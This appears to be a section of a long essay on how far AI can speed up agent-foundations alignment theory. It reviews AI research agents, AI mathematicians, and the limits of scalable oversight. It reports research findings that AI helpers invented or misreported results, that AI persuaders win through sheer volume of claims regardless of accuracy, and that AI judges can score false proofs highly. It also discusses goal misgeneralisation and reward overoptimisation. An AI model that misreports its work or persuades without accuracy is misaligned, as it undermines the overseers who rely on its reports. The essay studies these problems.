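Experiments give reviewers firmer evidence than argument alone, but AI agents can still run good experiments and draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.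 For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

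The agent working on tables found that several signals inside the model did not work and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" and a fallacy of proof by example. The experiments were real and repeatable, but the conclusion did not follow from them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misreported results to make its paper look stronger, so this was a failure of judgment, as in Wentworth's account.

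The reviewers were not convinced, partly because the papers were badly written. David Africa, who graded the one on personas, called it "dense and heavily hedged". So the study shows that agents produce poor research on open-ended questions, as Wentworth worries. He also worries that the errors will be convincing, and reviewing papers by a later model that writes well will test that.

The reviewers were also unusually well prepared, having spent months on the same questions. Ordinary reviewers are less reliable. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. Those papers had data and experiments, and agent foundations has fewer experts and fewer agreed standards.

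The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they say this may have influenced their choices. The researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly all the same problems, but they have not yet tested stronger models. Experiments could settle both questions, so the results provide little direct evidence about agent theory. Still, it would be surprising if agents showed better judgment on questions where experiments cannot correct them.

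### Persuasion without accuracy

A reviewer may also discuss a theory with the AI that wrote it, and AI systems are very good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

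The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. The experts were competing with the AI systems, not being persuaded by them, so this does not show that an AI can change a theorist's mind about her own subject. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

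The AI systems seem to have won by writing more, and faster. They replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The people being persuaded could hardly tell which claims were false. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and how strongly people felt the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

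Most research on agent theory has few facts to look up, but a long, fluent case for a bad definition could work in the same way. A simple precaution would be to let the AI make only a few points at a time and give the reviewer as long as she likes to answer each one. Waiting for the impression to fade would not help much, because the effects of AI and human persuaders both faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4.

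### Theorists as checkers

Nguyen and Africa could see what was wrong because they had already worked on the questions themselves. Theorists who have worked on agent theory could spot errors in the same way, even if the theory is unfinished. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which collects experts' comments on AI-written mathematics, includes a solution that offered an elaborate construction. The expert rejected it after finding a published result indicating that no such construction exists. Results like this let a reader quickly dismiss a bad proposal, however well written. The proof about fixed shutdown rewards lets readers dismiss some off-switch plans this way.

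Shortly after Wentworth's essay appeared, Abram Demski's *Anti-slop interventions* (2025) described what slop might do to a whole field. In his scenario, inadequate safety standards become the accepted ones. Someone then publishes the kind of idea the field needs, but it goes unnoticed among all the other work, and humanity soon goes extinct. A theorist in this scenario would have to recognise one good idea among many plausible ones, which is harder than finding the mistake in a single proof.

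AI systems could be able to end humanity and still produce slop if they were good at work with visible results and bad at work without them, though one commenter found this combination implausible. Demski hoped that people could make AI systems less sloppy, but another commenter pointed out that this might just mean making them more capable, which companies will do anyway. Improving theorists' own understanding avoids that problem, since it makes no AI system more powerful unless somebody builds on it.

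Clear concepts also help people who are not theorists. Someone discussing Wentworth's essay compared alignment with electrical engineering, where people understand electricity well enough that regulators can write sensible rules and average engineers can work without fooling themselves. If theorists understood agents that well, they would not have to read every paper.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, suggests that theorists take on a different job, which is to make problems legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. He argues that these people are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem remains open, but may release one with an illegible problem because they don't know about it. Solving legible problems can therefore do harm by bringing the release forward. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible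 is almost as good as solving it.

Theorists are well suited to making problems clear to others because they spend much of their time trying to say exactly what is wrong, as Soares and colleagues did with the shutdown problem.

Dai's argument is weakest in assuming that leaders stop for problems they can see. A commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". The commenter also suspected that many illegible problems are neglected for good reason. Dai replied with a list of philosophical questions, and the commenter answered that most of them could wait until people had built an AI that accepts correction. But nobody knows how to build such an AI, and that is itself a problem in agent foundations, so Dai's argument seems to hold at least there.

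Theorists have not shown that they are good judges, either. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists have spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment, and still can't tell who is right even though both men are honest. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning about relying on AI systems, which may not be honest, but it also gives a reason to doubt human theorists' judgment. If experts disagree about which alignment research is good, an AI company that wants a theorist to check its AI's work has to choose which theorist, and may choose one who already agrees with it.

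### Could AI-assisted oversight do the checking?

The main alternative is scalable oversight, in which AI helps humans judge the work. Carlsmith's alignment MVP would only have to match top human experts, and he thinks work at that level should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's. If AI assistance let ordinary machine-learning researchers judge agent theory reliably, companies would not need many theorists.

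Some evidence suggests that AI systems can find the flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within five points of the human baseline on proofs. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent could ask an AI reviewer for comments, and the reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the original authors, including that the failure of a few signals doesn't show that no signal works. The agents also checked their helpers' work and caught five cases of invented or misreported results.

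The AI reviewer found the fatal flaws but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether their reviewer was recognising quality.

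AI judges also share the weaknesses of the systems they judge. *The Mathematician's Assistant* notes that models are significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. In the test on 200 conjectures, a fresh copy of the same model reviewed each solution. Some AI judges have given near-perfect scores to false derivations. A company can reduce these problems by using a different model as the judge, but different companies train their models on much the same text.

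Splitting the evaluation into small pieces has limits too. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the job broken up and AI systems debating the work. He also expects that judging a paper paragraph by paragraph will often fail. In agent theory, the mistake may lie in how the definitions fit the paper's overall purpose, and someone reading one paragraph would have no reason to object.

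Some conceptual questions may become empirical as AI systems improve. Carlsmith notes that researchers proposed AI debate before any system was good enough to try it, and can now test it. Such tests will help with many questions about present systems, but they will help least with whether an agent can trust a more intelligent successor, because people need an answer before the successor exists.

Dai's hopes also come to depend on AI. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he doubts that even the greatest plausible human effort could make all the problems on his list clear to decision-makers, and suggests that future AI advisers might understand them. But those advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and it is hard for anyone to judge whether they are. Carlsmith found the leading AI systems of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, which is encouraging but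 well short of what the advisers would need.

Scalable oversight will probably take over much of the routine checking, such as whether a conclusion follows and whether anyone has already refuted it. Checking whether a definition captures what people care about is harder to hand over, since people have to say what they care about. This suggests that human clarity will matter more as AI makes theory easier to produce, though perhaps only the clarity of a fairly small number of theorists with very good judgment. Nobody has measured how good their judgment is.

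To test whether people can tell sound agent theory from convincing errors, researchers could collect sound and flawed arguments and have an AI rewrite them all so that the style didn't reveal which were flawed. Theorists would judge the arguments, and so would machine-learning researchers with and without AI help. If the machine-learning researchers with AI help did as well as the theorists, AI-assisted oversight could replace most human checkers. If the theorists did much better, companies would have a reason to hire them. The test would need new flaws, because theorists would already know the published ones. Kirgis and colleagues avoided the same problem by using unpublished papers, and theorists could contribute arguments whose flaws they have found but not yet published.

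## How far can AI mathematicians speed up agent theory?

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but a theorist also has to choose a question, define the ideas in it, guess what is true of them, check the proof and work out what the result means. How much AI speeds up agent theory depends on which of these steps it can take over and how long people take to do the rest.

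### The steps in one example

John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on "natural latents" includes all of these steps. They ask when two minds that observe different parts of the world will form the same concepts. This matters for alignment because people can tell an AI what they want only by using concepts it shares with them.

Their definition concerns two sets of observations and a hidden quantity behind them, which statisticians call a latent variable. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions. First, once you know the latent, one set of observations gives you no further information about the other. Second, either set alone gives you as much information about the latent as both sets together.

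Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and two people each watch a different 1,000 flips of it. The type of coin is very close to being a natural latent. First, if you already know the type, one person's flips don't help you predict the other's. Second, each person can identify the type from their own flips, with less than a one in a billion chance of being wrong. With only ten flips each, they would guess wrong about 27% of the time and could do better by pooling their flips, so the second condition would fail.

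Some latents contain randomness that no observation can settle. For example, a coin's type combined with the result of an unseen toss meets both conditions as well as the type alone does. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever such a natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, meaning one that people can work out from either set of observations.

If both conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. By the second condition, the two people have the same beliefs about the latent after each sees their own observations. Either person can therefore work out these beliefs, and a few more lines show that the beliefs also meet the first condition. They contain no information about how the unseen toss landed, because both people think heads and tails equally likely.

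In practice the conditions hold only approximately, as they do for the coin. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for settling the conjecture in this harder case. Someone first has to choose a measure of how far a latent falls short of the conditions, since the conjecture could be true on one measure and false on another. An AI mathematician could try a dozen measures, but no proof would show whether two minds that share a natural latent also share a concept in the sense people care about.

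### What AI mathematicians have proved

The table lists recent work by AI mathematicians, newest first.

| Date | Problem | Who posed it | How the answer was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | Leslie Valiant, in 1979 | Lean, plus three independent checking programs for one of the two proofs |
| October 2026 | Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Mathematicians and physicists, as a Millennium Prize problem | Lean, plus five physicists who compared the formal statement with the problem |
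| October 2026 | 372 open problems | Mostly mathematicians, though the model may have posed some | Lean for about 42%, and outside readers after publication |
| August to October 2026 | 68 Erdős problems | Paul Erdős posed or studied them, and Thomas Bloom chose them | Lean and a program called Comparator |
| February 2026 | Ten First Proof problems | Experts who had already solved them | Expert review |

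VP ≠ VNP is the conjecture that some mathematical expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently by arithmetic. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of it on 23 November. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), nobody had yet documented a full check by independent mathematicians.

The 372 problems come from the largest release so far, which OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and credited to an unreleased model. It contained 722 manuscripts, because some problems had several papers. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed some success on about 9% of them.

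Each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model mostly worked from a single prompt. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line from the prompt telling the model that even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew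 Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries that a few of the proofs without Lean versions may contain serious errors.

The Erdős problems give a more controlled measure, because every model gets one attempt at each problem on the same list, with up to $300 and 72 hours. Bloom, a mathematician, chose the 68 problems as the most difficult and interesting of 652 open ones, and thought them worthy of high-level journals. When Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. These figures don't show how much the models improved, since OpenAI did not have to keep to Epoch's limits, but they do show that a quarter of the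 list was solved in about two months.

In nearly all of this work, people had already written down the question in a settled vocabulary. But several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the October questions, which seemed too specific or too contrary to expert belief for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when a journalist asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already do some of the work of choosing questions and making conjectures, at least in fields with plenty of literature to learn from.

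### Old ideas and new ones

Many of the AI proofs combine existing ideas. In August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. Experts who studied one of them found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, Scientific American reports. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". The computing needed to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of OpenAI's previous model, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

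The Yang–Mills proof also builds on earlier work. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and mathematicians wanted a proof that its equations are consistent without simplifying approximations. Tadeusz Balaban had developed techniques for such a proof in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as saying that if there had been ten Balabans, "this would have been done by the 1990s".

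If Witten is right, that problem needed more labour rather than a new way of thinking, and Soares expects that kind of work to go faster with more researchers. Witten is much less hopeful about the other half of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles. He sees no earlier work there for an AI to build on and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

Like Balaban, a few people in agent theory have unfinished work that a machine could continue. An AI mathematician could drop each condition of Thornley's shutdown theorems in turn and either prove the theorem without it or describe an agent that meets the remaining conditions but not the theorem's conclusion. Each such agent would be a candidate for a safe design, though people would still have to ask whether anyone could train it and whether it would be useful.

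The puzzle of the five- and ten-dollar bills is more like Witten's second half. Theorists still lack the definition they need, so they have no precise statement to give a faster prover.

On the other side, Root.cz notes that many of the November results use a common framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers with several dimensions), and concludes that AI is creating new general tools as well as solving single problems. That would be a step towards forming the kind of concepts that Soares thinks take years to develop. In October, OpenAI's model lowered the best known exponent for how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Seven weeks later, the company published a proof that the exponent cannot go below 2.25, so one result can quickly lead to another.

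But new theorems are much weaker evidence for a definition of "goal" than for a framework for tensors, which we can judge by the theorems that follow from it.

### Proofs that people don't understand

Someone still has to confirm that a Lean proof answers the question people asked. For Yang–Mills, OpenAI brought together five physicists to compare the formal statement with the problem. They said they were satisfied 15 days after the company's announcement. The formal proof is about a million lines of code. The version in ordinary mathematical language is 1,147 pages long, and the physicists "do not claim to fully understand" it.

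Even when a formal proof is correct, the accompanying paper may explain a different proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result does not match the paper published with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. So mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the result is true may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

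Other papers are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model available to the public, about one of the high-profile results and got the answer that the paper was "a serious hallucination". OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

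How much AI-generated proofs help agent theory depends on what the theorems are for. Suppose an AI proves in Lean that a certain design always accepts shutdown under certain conditions. An engineer who wants to use this result needs to understand the design and the conditions, but not the proof, because Lean has checked it. In this case, being able to produce proofs easily is very valuable.

MIRI's theorists, however, mostly wanted to become less confused, and for that the proof itself often matters more than the result. The short argument about the two bills shows why the program goes wrong. From a million lines of Lean with the same conclusion, people would have learned that something was wrong with the program but very little about what. They would have to extract the idea themselves, or ask an AI to explain it and then check the explanation, since Lean would have verified only the proof.

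### What theorists report

Reports from theorists are few and much less enthusiastic. In March 2026 a colleague of Lorell's, apparently Wentworth, wrote in answer to the LessWrong question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* that Lorell was trying to give work to language models at least once a day. The models were most useful as a better search engine for finding known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally they could combine a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

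Asked later about Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, the colleague said it was too early to tell. The new models were definitely better at what earlier ones had already done fairly well. AI had sped up the colleague's programming dramatically, although its judgment about research code was mediocre. Apart from programming, the colleague said, it was still mostly a search engine. Someone set up a prediction market on whether this would change.

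Theorists found Sol of little use, yet a few months later another OpenAI model solved hundreds of open problems. Part of the explanation is that the October model was more capable and spent hours on each problem. But that can't be the whole explanation if, as one user quoted by thezvi claimed, agents running publicly available models, including Sol, had already solved some of the October problems. The more important difference is probably that OpenAI gave its model problems that mathematicians had already stated, whereas agent theorists often want help finding the right statement.

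Training data may matter too. Mathematics has hundreds of thousands of papers, and Epoch's test gives each model an offline collection of 476,000. A review of AI safety research quoted in the same LessWrong discussion listed only ten outputs in agent foundations for 2025, several of them blog posts. A model that works by combining published ideas has few to combine in agent foundations.

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, posted in October 2026, is a more encouraging example from a nearby subject. It examines why an agent might fail to carry out its own plan even when its preferences never change. Its writer, who worked under the researcher Richard Ngo at MATS, reports developing the mathematics with "substantial AI assistance".

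Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to close if the landlord raises the rent. Closing would hurt the shopkeeper too, so the landlord may not believe the threat, and the shopkeeper can't be sure of carrying it out. Game theorists usually test a plan by asking whether the player could gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. A variant of this test describes players who reach bad outcomes because they do not trust their future selves. The problem resembles robust delegation, with a later version of the same agent in place of a more intelligent successor.

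The starting definitions come largely from a standard 1991 textbook. The writer admits confusion about what "coherent" should mean for such a player, and offers only a tentative definition. So the AI seems to have helped most where the subject already had a mathematical language, while the writer was still struggling with the part that lacked one. A single post is weak evidence, but it matches what Lorell's colleague described.

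### Demski's plan for better tools

Abram Demski noticed the same difference in 2024. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, he wrote that language models helped him with programming but gave him "garbage" when he asked about the mathematical philosophy he works on. This puzzled him, since programmers and mathematical philosophers both translate ordinary language into something formal. He thought scarce training data and the difficulty of the subject only partly explained the difference. The models also tended to agree with whatever he said and summarise it back to him.

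Demski argued that making models more useful for safety research than for building more powerful AI should be a safety priority. He wanted engineers to connect language models to proof assistants, so that a model could turn parts of the user's reasoning into axioms and proofs. He also wanted feedback tools that would let a researcher highlight a faulty passage, choose or write a correction, and see how the model would behave afterwards before accepting the change.

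He proposed pairing each safety researcher or team with engineers who would build such tools. He warned that the researchers needed their own approach to safety. If their main approach was to use AI to speed up safety research, they could end up looking for research to speed up.

Companies have since made AI work extremely well with proof assistants for mathematics. In August, OpenAI's model found its ten arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. But the companies took a different direction from Demski, who wanted a collaborator that would ask questions before answering and thought the industry had a dangerous bias towards AI that works alone. OpenAI's October model, for example, worked almost entirely alone.

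The gap between programming and philosophy remains two years later and has probably widened. Demski's account suggests why. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the problems until the program worked. Lean now gives AI systems the same kind of feedback on proofs, but no program checks whether a definition is good.

Demski also suggested that he might be a better safety researcher than programmer, since language models help beginners more than experts. Expertise may also explain the more recent reports, in which someone on a training programme got substantial help while two experienced theorists got little. If so, AI may speed up agent theory partly by making it easier for new people to join, although that would not shorten the steps that need an expert. None of these reports is a systematic test, and Demski called in 2024 for somebody to run one.

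### How much time cheap proofs would save

To illustrate with invented numbers how much time faster proofs could save, suppose a theorist spends 4 weeks of a 52-week year choosing a question, 20 finding definitions, 6 making conjectures, 12 proving them, 4 checking the proofs and 6 working out what they mean.

| Change | Weeks needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 1 |
| Proving and checking take no time | 36 | 1.4 times |
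| The same, but unreadable proofs take twice as long to interpret | 42 | 1.2 times |
| Proving and checking take no time, and finding definitions takes half as long | 26 | 2 times |
| The same, and making conjectures takes no time | 20 | 2.6 times |

Even a prover that works instantly makes this theorist only 1.4 times as productive, and less if the proofs are hard to read. At 2.6 times the usual speed, the 25 years of serial work in Soares's model would still take almost ten years.

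The most important possibility, in the fourth row of the table, is that faster proofs also make definitions easier to find. Theorists test a definition partly by working out its consequences and checking whether any are absurd. The rule in the puzzle of the two bills looked reasonable until somebody worked out its consequences. With a good AI mathematician, a theorist could propose a rule in the morning and by the afternoon have a proof that an agent following it does something foolish. About a fifth of the October results were counterexamples, so models can find this sort of result.

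A failed attempt is much less informative. OpenAI's model claimed no result on about nine problems in ten. If an AI looks for an absurd consequence of a definition and finds none, the definition may be good or the search may have been too weak. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which would help people judge what a failure means.

At the October price and success rate, a theorist could run such a model on 20 conjectures for $2,000 to $20,000 and expect to settle one or two. The success rate for agent theory might be higher, because hardly anyone has tried to prove its conjectures, whereas experts had failed for decades to solve many of the October problems. It might be lower, because the model would have less published work to draw on.

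### Are good definitions now the scarce input?

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, definitions and well-chosen questions should become more valuable, since a theorist can now get many more theorems out of each one. Theorists whose main skill is proving difficult theorems will probably find that skill less valuable.

The argument depends on AI staying worse at definitions than at proofs. thezvi accepts that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at final verification, but thinks that will probably change soon. That may well be right for mathematics, but there is less reason to expect it soon in agent theory. A company can train a model on millions of proofs that Lean has accepted or rejected, but it has nothing comparable for definitions of agency.

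Good definitions are scarce, and so is the time of people who can understand and judge theorems. More theorems take up more of that time. A theorist who asks for 1,000 consequences of a definition has to work out which five matter.

Erdős's career suggests that posing precise questions is one practical response. He did so for decades, and mathematicians are still working through his questions. Because other people had put many of them into Lean, Epoch could assemble a test from them quickly. The statements of 50 of the test's 68 conjectures came from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system translated the rest into Lean, and Bloom checked that each translation matched the original problem.

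Agent theorists could write a similar library. It might include the natural-latents conjecture stated with several measures of error, Thornley's theorems with one condition removed, and the conditions under which debate between AI systems rewards honesty. Writing the statements would be slow, and theorists would disagree about some of them. But anyone with a capable model could then work on the problems, and if a statement turned out to be trivial or absurd, theorists could see from its proof which definition to repair.

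## Is a half-finished theory worth anything?

Agent theory will probably still be unfinished when transformative AI arrives, even with help from AI mathematicians. How much it is worth then depends on how its value grows as the work progresses.

### Two curves

On the incremental view, each result helps a little, so a theory's value rises in proportion to the share of the work completed. On the all-or-nothing view, a theory is worth nothing until theorists solve the core of the problem. Views in between are also possible.

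| Share of the theory completed | Incremental | All or nothing | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 75% | 75 | 0 | 15 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose theorists have a 20% chance of getting halfway in time and otherwise achieve nothing. Their work is then worth 10 points on the incremental view, the same as a 10% chance of finishing. The same work is worth 2 points on the view in between and nothing on the all-or-nothing view. Two funders who agree about the theorists' prospects can therefore reach opposite decisions.

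*beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each doubling produces the same amount of progress. Some people who compare causes assume this, and it favors small fields even more than linear returns would. In 2022 Soares estimated that three to six people were trying MIRI's sort of theory, which comes to roughly 45 person-years over a decade. If Cotton-Barratt is right, the next 45 person-years would advance the theory as much as the 90 after that. But on the all-or-nothing view, that progress is worth nothing unless the theory is finished.

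It is also hard to tell how far along a theory is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that alignment as a whole is 10–20% done. A more pessimistic writer thought ten years of research had produced useful descriptions of the problem, but did not think it had solved even a tenth of the central difficulties.

### Work that avoids the core

Soares (2022) makes MIRI's case for the all-or-nothing view in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work far outside its training, but its good behaviour will not. Evolution selected humans for having children, and once humans were clever enough they invented birth control. Similarly, developers might train an AI to make diamonds in many settings, only for it to do something else when its abilities took off. Soares thinks people have basically no idea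 how to keep a very capable system aimed at any one goal, even one as simple as making diamonds.

Most proposals Soares reviews assume this problem is already solved. For example, if AI systems were truthful, people could ask them whether they were plotting anything, but someone would still have to ensure that they stayed truthful through the change. Soares compares alignment research to "a field of contingency plans with no work going into a Plan A".

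Soares exempts some theorists from this criticism, including Garrabrant and Kosoy. He also exempts Wentworth's search for a common format behind all minds' concepts, which includes the work on natural latents. He doubts its main hypothesis but says that success would solve a big chunk of the problem. So even he thinks a solution can come in pieces, as long as the pieces are large and address the core of the problem.

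His view does not imply that people should stop. If only a finished programme counts, a programme's value depends on its chance of finishing, and starting more programmes raises the chance that at least one will finish. Soares writes that a hundred fairly independent attempts at the core, each as unpromising to him as Wentworth's, might put the odds in humanity's favour. If each had an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is 63%, compared with 5% for five attempts.

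### Wentworth's road trip

Wentworth argues that partial work can also be worthless because it may not fit the solution to the main problem. In *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress*, seven friends plan a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles in the days before online maps. While Alice works on the main question of which highway to take, one friend plans a stretch of road along the coast and another finds a petrol station there. Alice then chooses an inland highway, so the other two have wasted their time.

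Two other friends do better. One buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The other notices that only two easy passes lead through the mountains north of Los Angeles, and plans the last stretch from each pass to the hotel.

Wentworth argues that a solution to a side problem must work with whatever solution people eventually find to the main one, or it will be "completely worthless". Compatibility is easier for someone who solves the main problem, because everyone else will adapt to their solution.

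Much of an unfinished agent theory consists of side problems in this sense. The off-switch theorem, for example, holds for robots that maximise expected utility. If the right account of agency turns out to be different, the theorem may be true but not useful.

Ryan Greenblatt objected that many fields, such as medicine, computer chess and AI development, have no single main problem and progress mostly through many small improvements that hardly interfere with one another. Wentworth answered that such fields look like this because somebody has already solved their main problems. A mechanical engineer in the discussion gave an example that suits agent theory better. The hard part of designing a new surgical robot is usually working out the requirements, such as which instruments it must hold, and if those are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. Theorists who ask what "safe to switch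 off" should mean are likewise working on requirements.

Another commenter thought it reasonable to bet on a route, since a friend can plan around a 65% chance that Alice takes the inland highway. Wentworth agreed, but said the hard case is when nobody knows what the options are. Suppose a result is worth 10 points if it fits the eventual solution and nothing otherwise. With a 65% chance of fitting, it is worth 6.5 points on average. With a 5% chance, it is worth half a point, less than a modest result worth 2 points whatever the solution turns out to be. Agent theory is nearer the 5% case, so its theorists should prefer results that depend on few assumptions about the solution.

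Kaj, another commenter, defended apparently useless research by arguing that people cannot tell in advance which pieces will matter. Wentworth thought they often can, and suspected that researchers use this argument to avoid asking whether their own work is worthless. He is right that the argument would justify almost any research, but it does give a field some reason to pursue more than one approach.

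### Manheim's defence of theory

In 2023, David Manheim argued that incremental progress in agent foundations was worthwhile, in answer to Yudkowsky's view that time was too short for the field to matter. His main reason was that machine-learning researchers who work on safety often investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier. He also thought theory took few resources from other work, since safety research on language models was no longer short of money and many people suited to mathematics would not be equally good at machine learning. Finally, he pointed to the possibility of more time and to the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

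Readers asked for examples, and Manheim gave two. He said researchers study the insides of neural networks largely because of earlier worries that AI systems might deceive people. He also said theorists had predicted, as a case of Goodhart's law, that a system could keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which is called "goal misgeneralisation". Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

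One reader replied that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was not mathematical, so it could not show that mathematics was useful. Manheim was content to call it "foundational conceptual research" instead, which seems fair. The label matters less than whether the early work caused the later work or only came before it.

### Did the theory cause the later research?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways Goodhart's law operates, and Demski and Garrabrant included them in *Embedded Agency*. In the simplest, the measure is the true quantity plus some noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly. In a more dangerous one, optimizing hard enough for the measure leads to cases where it no longer tracks the goal at all.

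Gao and colleagues used the simplest case of the theory, in which the measured score is true quality plus noise, to interpret an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model to score well with a second model that imitates human judges. To see what happens when the imitation is imperfect, Gao and colleagues used a fixed model in place of the humans and trained other models to imitate it. If true quality has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, the theory predicts that when the measured score rises by 4 points, true quality should rise by 3. It also predicts that quality should never fall as the score rises.

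In the experiment the curve rose and then fell, so either the noise did not meet the assumptions or another of the four mechanisms was at work. The theory did help the experimenters by giving them a way to separate two effects. But they would probably have measured the curve without it, because the worry about machines that pursue a badly chosen objective goes back at least to Norbert Wiener in 1960. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still cites the four mechanisms as background to its measurements.

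The evidence of influence is better for goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent dodged the obstacles as well as before, but ran past the coin and stopped at the end. Putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

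Theorists had suggested two of the other experiments. Evan Hubinger proposed a maze in which the cheese always sits in one corner during training. Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which an agent earns reward only for opening chests, and keys are scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though extra keys earned it nothing.

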